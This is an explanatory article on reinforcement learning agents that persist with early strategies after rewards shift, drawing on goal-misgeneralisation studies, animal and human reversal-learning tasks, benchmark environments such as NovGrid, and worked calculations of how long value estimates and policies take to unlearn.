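# Over-generalisation of early strategies when rewards change in reinforcement learning

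## What over-generalising an early strategy means

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that its environment returns after each action. An agent over-generalises an early strategy when it keeps applying a simple rule, learned early in training, in conditions where the rule no longer earns the reward that reinforced it.

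Suppose a grid holds 20 items, and an agent receives +1 for each of the first 10 it collects and −1 for each later one. An agent that collects everything scores 10 − 10 = 0, while an agent that stops at ten scores 10. If every training episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends when the agent collects its tenth item, both strategies score 10, so the training reward doesn't favour either.

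This example illustrates most of the field's basic terms. The *state* is the current situation, which here consists of the agent's position, the positions of the remaining items and the number already collected. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, so "collect everything" and "stop at ten" are both policies. A *value estimate* is the agent's current prediction of the return from a state, or from an action in that state. Many algorithms correct this estimate after each step by a fraction of the prediction error. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best.

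The two policies differ in true value only because of what happens after the tenth item. If an agent already holds *c* items, with *c* no greater than 10, collecting every remaining item returns (10 − *c*) − 10, or −*c*, while stopping at ten returns 10 − *c*. The gap is 10 for any such *c*. Discounting narrows it. If the agent starts with no items, collects one per step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, collecting everything returns about 4.2 and stopping at ten returns about 6.5.

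Exploration cannot reveal this gap in the shortened episodes, because states beyond the tenth item never occur in them. When a neural network first meets such a state, it will still produce an action, extrapolating from states in which picking things up was always rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently in a test. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting parameters, and on the model's inductive biases, the kinds of solution its design favours. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn a stand-in for the intended objective when the stand-in uses simpler features or earns reward more often. Agents are likely to learn "collect everything"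 because it needs no counting.

A little contrary experience can break the tie. If a fraction *p* of training episodes run until the grid is empty, stopping at ten is better by 10*p* on average, which is only 0.2 when *p* is 2%. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the far right of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin itself when just 2% of training levels had it somewhere else. That percentage may not carry over to other games.

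### Whether the rule has changed or only seems to

A *reward shift* is any change in which outcomes earn reward, or in how much they earn. A *reward reversal* is a shift that makes the formerly better choice the worse one. The *trigger* is what causes the shift, such as reaching a step count, a number of items or a level of performance. Whether the 20-item grid contains a reward shift depends on what the agent can observe.

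The standard model of the problem, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and that this dependence does not change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the state must contain the information needed for prediction, or the agent is solving a different problem from the intended one. The grid meets this condition if the agent can read a counter of collected items. The reward for picking up an item is +1 when the counter is below 10 and −1 otherwise. Because this rule never changes, the environment is stationary, and the agent needs a conditional policy that collects items until the counter reaches 10 and then stops. If collected items vanish, a view of the whole grid can replace the counter, since the agent can work out the count from the items that remain.

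The agent loses that information if its field of view is narrow or if items grow back. In an example from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava square, the current image shows whether the agent is standing on an item but not which items it visited earlier. One repair is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant events and passes its state to the agent. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a reward that depends on history becomes a fixed function once the machine's state is added to the environment's state. Such a machine cannot count without limit, but a threshold at ten items needs only eleven machine states, one for each count from zero to ten.

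Without that help, the agent faces a *non-stationary environment*, one whose rewards or dynamics change over time in a way the agent's observations do not fully reveal. The same move in what looks like the same situation earns a reward of +1 early on and −1 later. Such an environment can also be described as fixed but partly hidden. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, states this formally in a proposition. If time is added to the state but hidden from the agent, a reward that changes over time becomes a fixed function of the larger, partly hidden state.

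The review also sorts changes by what drives them. A driver is *active* if the agent's own actions change it, as with an item counter, and *passive* if the change comes regardless of what the agent does, as when an operator rewrites the scoring halfway through. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, describe a common passive setup in which the environment switches reward functions every τ steps, and the agent sees neither τ nor the moment of the switch.

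How much one can fairly expect of an agent depends on what causes the reward to change. If a hidden counter of the agent's pick-ups triggers the change, an agent that remembers its pick-ups can reconstruct the count and, after some experience of the threshold, stop in time. An unannounced change from outside would not show up in the agent's record of its own actions, so the first unexpected −1 is the earliest possible sign, and the agent may need several if rewards are noisy. Some loss after such a change is therefore unavoidable, and only the loss that continues once the evidence is sufficient counts against the agent.

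### Three failures that look alike

Suppose an observer watches an agent pick up its fifteenth item and lose a point. That sight alone is compatible with three different failures.

The agent may never have had evidence of the new rule, as with the shortened episodes, and longer training of the same sort will not fix this. The category is not sharply defined, though. In Monster Gridworld, a small game that Shah and colleagues built, training included the information that separated the right goal from the wrong one, yet agents still learned to favour the wrong one.

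The agent may also have the evidence but update slowly. Shah and colleagues show something close to this in another game, Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward by chopping trees. The more trees it leaves standing, the faster they grow back. The agent learns without resets. At first it is so unskilled that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes competent, it usually clears the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to leave trees alone when few remain. Part of that delay is probably because the agent can learn little from a bare grid. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and no further learning could restore the reward.

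The speed of this correction depends heavily on exploration. An agent that over-collects gets evidence of the change through its own behaviour, because it loses a point for every surplus item. If the shift instead makes a long-abandoned action valuable, an agent that never tries that action will get no evidence of the change.

The third possibility is that the agent has lost *plasticity*, its neural network's ability to learn from new data. Researchers have not settled on a cause. Tang and colleagues list several possible causes, including units that have become permanently inactive, the gradual loss of useful properties that the network had at the start, changes in the size of the numbers it must predict, and bad tuning. One way to check for lost plasticity is to train a fresh network on the same post-shift experience. If the fresh network learns quickly and the old one does not, more data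 of the same kind may not fix the old network.

Lost plasticity is easy to confuse with missing information. In Tang and colleagues' foraging experiments, agents without memory lost plasticity, and published remedies helped somewhat, but giving agents a memory from which to construct the hidden state helped most. Too much plasticity can also be harmful, because a network that adapts quickly to recent experience can overwrite skills it will need again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

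### Frozen policies, continuing learners and in-context adaptation

Not every agent can have all three failures. A *frozen policy*, meaning a trained agent whose parameters no longer change, cannot be called slow to update because it makes no updates. The useful test is to place it in the new conditions and compare it with an agent that trained there. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call freezing a policy after training "train-then-fix" and include some of the field's best-known systems as examples, such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo.

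A *continuing learner* still updates its parameters after the reward shift. Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose developers retrain it on users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. A single score after the shift is not very informative for such a learner, because it depends on when the score is taken. The test has to follow the agent through the change and record how long the old behaviour lasts, preferably compared with a fresh learner.

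Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents should keep learning if they still receive a reward signal and cannot master their whole environment, partly because goals change, for example when regulations or the priorities of the people in charge change. This is a strong argument against freezing agents, but continued training does not by itself remove what they learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze and then a different kind. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal.

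*In-context adaptation* is a change in behaviour caused by the history an agent can see or remember, while its parameters stay fixed. A frozen policy with memory can, in principle, drop a strategy after a few bad rewards. An experimenter can test for this by fixing the parameters and varying the history.

Shah and colleagues report a case in which the agent did not adapt. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. The agent had had little need to use that information in training, because the expert was reliable.

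### Origins in psychology

Psychologists had tests for this sort of persistence decades before deep reinforcement learning. In *reversal learning*, an animal chooses between two stimuli, only one of which brings a reward. Once the animal reliably chooses that one, the experimenter switches the reward to the other. *Perseveration* is continuing to choose the previously rewarded stimulus after the switch.

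Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, point out that attraction to the previously rewarded stimulus and continued avoidance of the previously unrewarded one can both slow an animal's adjustment to a reversal. They argue that both influences can affect choices at any stage, because both stimuli are present on every trial. They therefore object to the common reading of early errors as a sign of attraction and late errors as trouble learning the new pairing. Similarly, an artificial agent's value estimate can be too high for the old option and too low for the new one. The review also describes evidence that practice does not always increase rigidity. Subjects learn later reversals in a series faster than earlier ones, and prolonged training on the original choice can make the reversal easier.

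Some human versions of the task add noise to the rewards. *Brief Report*, a feasibility study with autistic participants, used a version in which the correct location was rewarded on 80% of choices and the wrong one on 20%. The two locations swapped without warning once a participant had chosen correctly on 8 of 10 consecutive trials. With those odds, a single unrewarded choice is weak evidence of a swap, so some persistence is reasonable.

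In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg developed, a person matches cards by colour, form or number and hears only whether each match was correct. The sorting rule normally changes without warning after the person gives ten correct answers in a row, according to *Cognitive network reconstruction in individuals who use opioids*. Errors that follow the old rule count as perseverative, and *Plasma Phospholipid Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Associations with Neurocognition* distinguishes them from errors with no clear relation to an earlier rule.

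The closest precursor to the 20-item grid is probably Abraham Luchins's water-jar task, the classic demonstration of the *Einstellung effect*, in which a practised method keeps people from seeing a better one. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) used a version of it. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can obtain 100 units by filling the second jar and subtracting the first once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several such problems, the person gets jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised formula still works, but so does 15 + 3. The formula fails on later problems, such as jars of 14, 39 and 8 with a target of 6, where it gives 9 and the answer is 14 − 8. Only these last problems match over-generalisation in the strict sense, because the formula still reaches the target in the middle ones, though in more steps than necessary.

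People may persist with an early strategy even when they can see an alternative. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, which used a different test of mental set, attributes this persistence to how participants understood the problem and to their unwillingness to explore.

### What the word "heuristic" claims

A *heuristic* here means a simple learned rule of action that earned reward in the conditions where the agent learned it. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network stores an explicit rule, such as "collect every item", in its parameters.

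Research on *goal misgeneralisation* takes a similar approach. The term describes an agent that competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that earned reward in training but is not the intended one. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when it behaves in a way that performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. For goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes agents that merely break down. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction statistically. Under their criterion, the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but its path is more probable under a model of reward-seeking agents than under a model of arbitrary policies.

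Several rules can fit the same behaviour. An agent that empties the 20-item grid might be following "collect everything" or "go to the nearest item", and if the items are identical, an observer cannot tell which. Langosco and colleagues had this problem with CoinRun, where an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level could be following "move right" or "go to the wall at the end". They needed further experiments to distinguish the two, and the results favoured "move right".

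## How environments with changing rewards are built and scored

To build an environment that tests for over-generalisation, an experimenter has to choose what triggers the change, what changes, how many situations it affects, whether anything signals it, and whether it happens once or repeatedly.

### When the change happens

The simplest approach is to change the rewards at a fixed point in training. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit of small grid worlds, lets the experimenter choose the training episode at which the rules change. Every agent then gets the same amount of practice before the change, but slower learners will be less skilled by that point and may not yet have a strategy to over-generalise.

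Rewards can also change after a fixed number of trials. In a task from *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), participants choose among three stimuli for 90 trials, and the stimulus most likely to be rewarded changes every 15 trials. An agent that experiences many such switches could learn to expect them on schedule, and would look flexible without responding to its losses.

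Other triggers depend on the agent's behaviour, like the item count in the 20-item grid. For *The development of FEDUPP*, Yao, Libster and colleagues (2026) gave mice a two-port feeding device that switched the working port after every 25 pellets. A performance criterion delays the change until the agent has mastered the old rule. *AbideGym*, by Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025), instead uses a timeout, which changes the rules if the agent stops moving for too long.

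Random timing makes a switch hard to anticipate. *NS-Gym*, a toolkit by Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has built-in schedules for random, continuous, stepwise and periodic changes. Experimenters who use random times should test every agent on the same set, because otherwise an agent can seem more flexible just because its switches came at easier times.

### What changes and how far it reaches

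A change can affect the sign of a reward (the eleventh item subtracts a point), its location (the goal moves to another corner), the effect of an action (one "forward" command moves the agent two squares), the meaning of an observation (the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one) or the dynamics more broadly (gravity becomes stronger). These categories overlap, since a new key colour also changes what happens when the agent tries the door.

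Balloch's later dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), distinguishes more formally between the *domain*, which consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states, and the *task*, which consists of the reward function and the optimal solutions. A pure reward shift changes only the task, while a change in dynamics changes the domain and also changes the task if it makes a different solution optimal.

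How to interpret a drop in performance depends on whether the rewards or the environment's physics changed. After a reward reversal between two familiar options, the agent already has the skills it needs, so if it keeps choosing the old option, that is fairly direct evidence of persistence. After a change in gravity, an agent may fail because it has not yet learned to balance under the new forces, even if it has abandoned its old strategy.

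Some experimenters change payoffs directly. In *Characterizing robustness of strategies to novelty in zero sum open worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested 30 agents for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, under 20 altered payoff tables. They measured how much each agent's relative performance changed and how much each alteration disrupted the whole population.

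Experimenters also choose how much of the environment to change. They can change how one door works or how all doors work, for example. Balloch and colleagues expected agents to react differently to the two, but left this dimension out of NovGrid. A change that affects many responses at once can test inference. In the text-based task in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), each of two hidden contexts has its own fixed set of correct responses to several stimuli. When the context switches, an agent that knows both sets can infer the remaining responses from its first error, while one that has only memorised individual responses must relearn them one at a time. A narrow change tests whether an agent works out how it affects the rest of the environment. The LoCA design does this by changing the reward at only one of two terminal states.

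### Cues and repetition

With a cue, an agent only has to respond to a signal, which is easier than detecting a change. In NS-Gym, the agent can receive no notice, a yes-or-no flag that some parameter has changed, or the flag together with the size of the change. An agent that plans ahead can also receive a snapshot of the current environment to plan with. If an agent fails without notice but succeeds with a flag, it was probably failing to detect the change. If it still fails when it knows the new value, it has trouble using the information. Many tests give no notice, including the foraging setup with a hidden switching interval described earlier and, for language models, a two-planet task and a test of tool reliability.

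A single change in rewards tests how an agent handles a change it has not learned to expect. Repeated changes provide more data, but they also let the agent practise. Animals reverse faster later in a series, so an average over ten reversals mixes initial persistence with a learned expectation that rules will change. The first reversal should therefore be scored separately.

### Three versions of the 20-item grid

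The choices above turn the earlier example into at least three different experiments.

The rule never changes in the *visible-counter* version, so this version cannot test whether an agent detects a change. It can test generalisation if the experimenter trains an agent on the shortened episodes, freezes it and lets it play on to the twentieth item. If an agent trained on full episodes still over-collects, hidden information is not the reason.

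In the *hidden-counter* version, the agent must rely on memory. A frozen agent that stops at the first penalty takes 11 items and scores 9, one point less than an agent that keeps count. The experimenter can also test in-context adaptation by varying the threshold from episode to episode. Counting to ten then no longer works, but an agent that stops at the first penalty still scores only one point below the best possible.

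The third version *changes the rule between training runs*. In the first run, all 20 items are worth +1, so the best strategy is to collect everything, which scores 20. In the second, items after the tenth are worth -1, and the agent continues training from its existing parameters. The old strategy now scores 10 points below the best possible score in every episode. If a counter is visible in both runs, the agent has the information it needs, although it had no reason to use the counter in the first run. This version can measure slow updating, and it can also measure lost plasticity if a fresh network is trained for comparison.

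### The mouse spout task and performance triggers

A performance trigger changes the rewards once the learner does well enough, as in one task for mice. In *FreiBox*, De La Crompe, Schneck and colleagues (2023) built a box in which a mouse licks one of two spouts, only one of which gives water. After the mouse has learned which one, the water moves to the other spout. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 9 mice over 64 sessions. The spouts swapped roles once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards over the last 15 trials, and each session contained three reversals in about 100 trials.

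De La Crompe and colleagues give the criterion as 70% correct over 15 trials, with at least 15 trials in a block (the period between two switches), while *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) gives 75% and at least 20 trials. Over 15 trials, these thresholds require 11 and 12 correct choices respectively. The difference is small, but replicating the task requires the exact rule because it determines how well established the old choice is when the reward moves.

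De La Crompe and colleagues moved the reward only after the mice had met a criterion for learning where it was. A mouse that had never settled on the left spout could not perseverate on it after the reward moved. All eight mice needed more trials on average to succeed after a reversal than in the original learning.

The drawback is that faster learners face more reversals. Suppose two agents each get 100 trials. One reaches the criterion 20 trials after each switch, so it faces reversals after trials 20, 40, 60 and 80. The other takes 45 trials and faces them after trials 45 and 90. If both make four perseverative errors per reversal, the faster learner finishes with 16 and the slower one with 8. An agent that never reaches the criterion makes none. The faster learner also gets more practice at reversing, which may improve its later scores.

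If all agents get the same number of reversals, as in the mouse data, slow learners train longer on each old rule. It is better to compare first reversals with first reversals and second with second, and to report how many trials came before each. Another option is *yoking*, in which one agent's switch times also apply to a second agent. This equalises exposure but may move the reward before the second agent has learned where it is.

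Switching the rule after a set number of pellets also makes block length depend on accuracy. A mouse that always chooses the working port finishes a 25-pellet block in 25 pokes, while one that is right half the time needs about 50. Yao and colleagues therefore also score accuracy over the first 25% of pokes in a block, so that blocks of different lengths can be compared. But that is about 6 pokes for the accurate mouse and 12 for the other, so the score compares animals with unequal experience of the new rule.

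### Measures of persistence and recovery

The trials after a switch are numbered 1 to *T*. On trial *t* the agent makes choice *a*ₜ and receives reward *r*ₜ. Let μ(*a*) be the expected reward of option *a* under the new rule, and μ* the highest expected reward available.

- *Perseveration length* is the number of consecutive choices of the formerly best option, starting from trial 1: *L* = min{*t* : *a*ₜ ≠ old option} − 1.
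- *Lose-shift rate* is the share of unrewarded choices after which the agent changes option: (losses followed by a different choice) ÷ (losses followed by any choice).
- *Post-switch regret* is the expected reward lost compared with the best choices: *R*(*T*) = Σ [μ* − μ(*a*ₜ)], summed over trials 1 to *T*.
- *Recovery time* is the first trial at which average reward over the last *w* trials reaches a threshold θ: min{*t* ≥ *w* : (*r*ₜ₋w₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ) ÷ *w* ≥ θ}.
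- *Area under the post-switch curve* is the total reward after the switch: *A*(*T*) = Σ *r*ₜ, summed over the same trials.

Expected area equals *T*μ* − *R*(*T*), so area and regret rank agents the same way over an equal number of trials, apart from chance variation in the rewards. The other measures can rank agents differently. For example, two agents might each spend ten trials choosing between O, the old option, which now gives a reward of 0, and N, the new option, which gives a reward of 1.

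| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | O O O N N N N N N N | O N O N O N O N O N |
| Perseveration length | 3 | 1 |
| Lose-shift rate | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Post-switch regret | 3 | 5 |
| Recovery time (three rewards in a row) | trial 6 | not within 10 trials |
| Area | 7 | 5 |

Agent B looks more flexible by perseveration length and lose-shift rate, but it only alternates between choices, while Agent A persists for three trials and then solves the problem. The *win-stay rate*, the share of rewarded choices that the agent repeats, is 100% for A and 0% for B, so reporting it distinguishes them. Mice sometimes alternate too. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* modelled the mouse data as a mixture of three strategies, one of which was to switch spouts whether or not the last choice had been rewarded. The mice used this strategy mostly for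 a few trials at the start of a block.

The ranking also depends on the window length, *T*. After four trials, B has less regret than A (2 against 3). Their regret is equal after trials five and six, and A has less from the seventh onwards. An experimenter who picks *T* after seeing the results can therefore choose whether A or B scores better.

Lose-shift rate should also exclude the choice on trial 1 after a rule change, because that choice follows an outcome produced by the old rule and so doesn't measure the response to the new one. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior without disrupting individual difference structure* (2026) similarly excludes trials at the start of a block when the preceding trial belonged to another condition. A high lose-shift rate isn't always desirable. If the better option is rewarded 80% of the time, an agent that shifts after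 every loss abandons it after one choice in five.

### Controls

Reward can drop after a switch even if the switch didn't cause it, because deep reinforcement learning can be unstable even when nothing changes. To check for this, the experimenter adds a *no-shift branch* by copying the agent just before the switch, then continuing one copy under the old rule and the other under the new one. If both copies decline, something besides the switch is responsible.

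An agent trained from scratch on the new reward is the baseline for learning speed and final performance. If it learns to stop at ten items in 200 episodes and the experienced agent takes 600, earlier training has slowed the experienced agent down. If both take 600, learning is slow because the new task is hard. Without this baseline, a recovery threshold based on performance before the switch can also mislead, because that level may be unattainable for any agent under the new rule.

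Agents also need *matched memory*, because otherwise a low score on a test such as the hidden-counter grid could come from either forgetting or slow learning. How much memory they need depends on the task. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* found that a history of three trials best predicted the mice's choices. Three trials are more than enough for "stay after a win, switch after a loss", the optimal policy when one spout always gives a reward and the other never does, but too few to keep a count of ten.

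*Matched exploration* matters most when the old option still gives rewards, because losses then don't drive the agent away from it. With two options, an agent that chooses at random on 10% of trials tries the neglected option on 5% of them, or once every 20 trials on average. If the random share has fallen to 2%, it tries that option once every 100 trials on average. The agent that explores less will look more rigid even if both learn equally well from what they see. Balloch's dissertation compared 11 exploration methods on five environmental changes and found that methods which promote varied experience and use randomness helped agents adapt most. The differences between methods shrank sharply when a change made the task harder.

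### NovGrid, AbideGym and an unreported key task

NovGrid adds sudden changes to MiniGrid, a widely used set of grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. Balloch and colleagues sort its 11 example changes partly by how they affect the best solution. A *barrier* makes the solution longer, as when a door needs two keys instead of one. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, as when a locked door becomes unlocked. A *delta* leaves the length the same, as when a different key opens the door. A shortcut can reveal persistence that produces no sign of failure, because an agent that keeps fetching the unnecessary key still reaches the goal.

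Most of these changes alter the environment's dynamics. Balloch and colleagues explicitly exclude changes to the external reward, and none of their examples makes a formerly good outcome bad. Moving the goal is a borderline case, because it changes where the reward is but not how much the agent gets for reaching it. Making lava harmless is another. In the 2022 version, lava initially ends the episode with no reward. In the dissertation's example, it initially carries a one-point penalty, so the change removes that penalty as well as the danger. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never discover that it has become safe.

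Balloch and colleagues trained a baseline agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a 6×6 grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 steps, they switched which key opened the door. Performance fell to about 0.05, rose to 0.22 after one more episode of training, and levelled off at around 0.8 some 300,000 steps after the change. They compared the agent with a random one, which never earned any reward. This comparison shows that the trained agent recovered useful behaviour, but judging whether 300,000 steps is slow would require comparing it with an agent trained from scratch with the second key.

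The definition of NovGrid's *resilience* measure has changed, so anyone comparing scores has to check which version was used. The 2022 paper defines it as how far the old policy outperforms a random agent after the change, so higher is better. In the dissertation, it is the drop from the agent's best earlier performance, which makes lower scores better.

AbideGym also builds on MiniGrid, but its changes happen within an episode. At first, a key opens a door on the way to the goal. If the agent goes too many steps without moving, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears that unlocks the door instead. Longer inactivity enlarges the grid, for example from 4×4 to 6×6, and sends the agent back to the start. The dynamics and layout change, but the goal stays the same. The tile is also a visible cue.

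With the timeout, weaker agents face more rule changes, which is the reverse of the confound in the mouse task. A competent agent that never pauses will never face the new rule. Aryan and colleagues also describe being stuck in a loop as a form of inactivity, but the counter tracks steps since the agent's last move, so an agent walking in circles keeps resetting it. They illustrate the intended adaptation with idealised timelines rather than results from trained agents.

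*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) describes a key-and-door task with a true reward reversal, in which the red key earns +10 and the blue key −1, and then the values swap. The paper proposes raising an agent's learning rate when outcomes are worse than expected. Tiwari predicts that standard agents will keep picking the red key after the swap, but reports no results for this task, only for a maze and CartPole, a pole-balancing game.

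The CartPole test changes the dynamics at episode 500, when gravity rises from 9.8 to 30 and the pole's mass doubles. Recovery time is the number of episodes until average reward returns to 195. Tiwari reports 45 episodes for the new method and no recovery for PPO, but PPO's learning rate had by then decayed almost to zero, which would hold back any learner. Another comparison agent has a listed recovery time of more than 800 episodes, although a 1,000-episode run leaves only 500 after the change. A version of the new method without the learning-rate boost also failed, which suggests that the boost matters, but a PPO agent whose learning rate stays high throughout would be a fairer comparison.

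## Calculations: how long an old estimate resists new rewards

Even an agent that learns exactly as designed needs time to give up an old strategy. For simple learners, a short calculation gives the delay. The learners below face the same situation on every trial and receive rewards without noise. The action they first learned to prefer always returns +1 until a single unannounced change, after which it always returns −1.

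### Averaging past rewards

Suppose the agent estimates an action's value as the plain average of every reward that action has returned, and keeps taking the action after its reward changes from +1 to −1. After *n* rewards of +1 and *m* rewards of −1, the estimate is (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + *m*). It reaches zero when *m* = *n*, so after 1,000 rewards of +1, it takes 1,000 rewards of −1 to bring the estimate to zero. The first −1 lowers it by about 0.002.

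Zero is only halfway to the new true value of −1. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, calculate that the error in such an average shrinks to 1/(*k* + 1) of its original size only after *k* times as many steps as came before the change. Removing 90% of the error left by 1,000 rewards therefore takes 9,000 more. If the reward then changed again, removing 90% of the new error would take another 90,000. In their example, a game of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs change every 3,000 steps, learners that averaged over their whole history slowed down markedly after the first change and even more after the second.

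With a constant step size α, each reward moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards that reward, however many rewards came before. An estimate that starts at +1 therefore equals −1 + 2(1 − α)ᵐ after *m* rewards of −1. With α = 0.1, it is 0.06 after six such rewards and −0.04 after seven. The disadvantage is that when rewards are random, this estimate fluctuates about as much as an average of only 19 rewards.

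An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate switches when the old action's estimate falls below the other action's, so the threshold is zero only if the other action's estimate is zero. If that estimate is −0.5, the plain average takes 3,000 bad rewards to reach it, and the constant-step estimate takes 14 to pass it. If the other action used to return −1 and the agent has not tried it since, its estimate is still −1. The old action's estimate approaches −1 but never falls below it, so the agent never switches, even if the other action now returns +1.

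### A policy that is nearly certain

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose there are two actions and one parameter, *d*, the log-odds of the old action. The probability of the old action is then *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% when *d* = 0 and 99% when *d* is about 4.6. After the reversal, the old action gives a reward of −1 and the new one +1, so the expected reward is 1 − 2*p*. Its slope with respect to *d* is −2*p*(1 − *p*). With learning rate η, the expected update to *d* is therefore −2η*p*(1 − *p*).

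If the updates are small enough to treat as continuous, adding up the time spent at each value of *d* gives the delay until the odds are even. Because 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] equals 2 + eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ, the result is

delay = (2*d* + eᵈ − e⁻ᵈ) ÷ 2η.

| Probability of the old action at the reversal | First expected update to *d* | Delay to even odds | Delay if η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.18η | 6.6/η | 66 updates |
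| 0.99 | −0.02η | 54/η | 541 updates |
| 0.999 | −0.002η | 506/η | 5,064 updates |

An almost certain agent unlearns slowly because the old action barely changes *d* and the agent rarely tries the new one. At *p* = 0.999, it takes the old action 999 times in 1,000, and each reward of −1 lowers *d* by only 0.001η. The new action lowers *d* by 0.999η, but the agent tries it once in 1,000 trials. Each action therefore contributes half of the expected change. Most implementations also subtract the reward the agent expects. Once that expectation has fallen to about −1, another reward of −1 produces almost no update, and nearly all the learning comes from the rare trials of the new action.

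Behaviour hardly changes for most of this period. If *p* starts at 0.999, almost 90% of the delay passes before it falls to 0.99. The delay also depends on how long the old rule lasted. If the rewards were the mirror image before the change, the same formula gives the time the agent took to climb from even odds to *p*, so unlearning takes as long as learning did, as it does with the plain average.

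*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same factor slows the standard softmax policy, which keeps a separate score for each action. With two scores, the log-odds move twice as fast as in the table, so the delay from 0.999 is 253/η. The paper proposes changing each score by the action's *advantage* (its reward minus the policy's average reward) without multiplying by the action's probability. The log-odds then fall by 2η per update, and the delay from 0.999 drops to 3.5/η.

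However, this change also lets certainty build up faster under the old rule. If either method starts from even odds and makes 1,000 updates, it needs about 1,000 more to return to even odds. Hennes and colleagues also suggest capping the scores to avoid numerical problems. A cap also limits the delay, since certainty stops growing once the scores reach it.

With three or more actions, training can even strengthen a policy's preference for an inferior action. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose three actions return 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy takes them 0.1%, 98.9% and 1% of the time. The worst action lowers the average reward to about 0.892, which gives the 0.9 action a small positive advantage. Each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the 0.9 action's score rises about 70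 times as fast as the best action's.

With the same rewards, Mei and Osband started a policy that took the worst action 94% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. The policy moved towards the second-best action, which had a reward of 0.9, and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape it. An agent can therefore abandon the worst action and then stall on the second-best one. In an earlier simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the policy stayed near an inferior action for about 8 million updates.

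One way to limit certainty is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for random choices. In the two-action example, a bonus of 0.5 times the policy's entropy keeps *p* below about 98.2% however long the old rule lasts, so the delay is at most 31/η. But the agent then keeps choosing the wrong action on about 1.8% of trials, even if the rewards never change.

A related problem arises when language models train on groups of sampled answers, each scored relative to its group. According to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), the update vanishes when every answer earns the same reward, and for right-or-wrong rewards the signal scales with √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. In the two-action example, if the groups were large, this scaling would shorten the delay to about 63/η when the old action starts at a probability of 0.999. In groups of eight, however,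 all eight answers would be the old one 99.2% of the time, so all would earn −1 and the model would learn nothing from them.

### Replay buffers full of old rewards

Many agents train repeatedly on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. In a full first-in-first-out buffer, each new record replaces the oldest. Suppose such a buffer holds *N* records, all with a reward of +1 for the old action, and every new record has a reward of −1 for the same action. After *m* new records, the mean stored reward is 1 − 2*m*/*N*, which reaches zero when *m* = *N*/2. For a buffer of one million records, that takes 500,000 steps.

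If the buffer holds only *n* records when the reward changes, the delay is *n* or *N*/2, whichever is smaller. The buffer therefore acts like a plain average with a limited memory. The delay is longer if the agent avoids the old action. If only one new record in ten concerns that action, the mean stored reward for it does not reach zero until new records fill 91% of the buffer. The network's estimate lags further because it moves only gradually towards the stored rewards.

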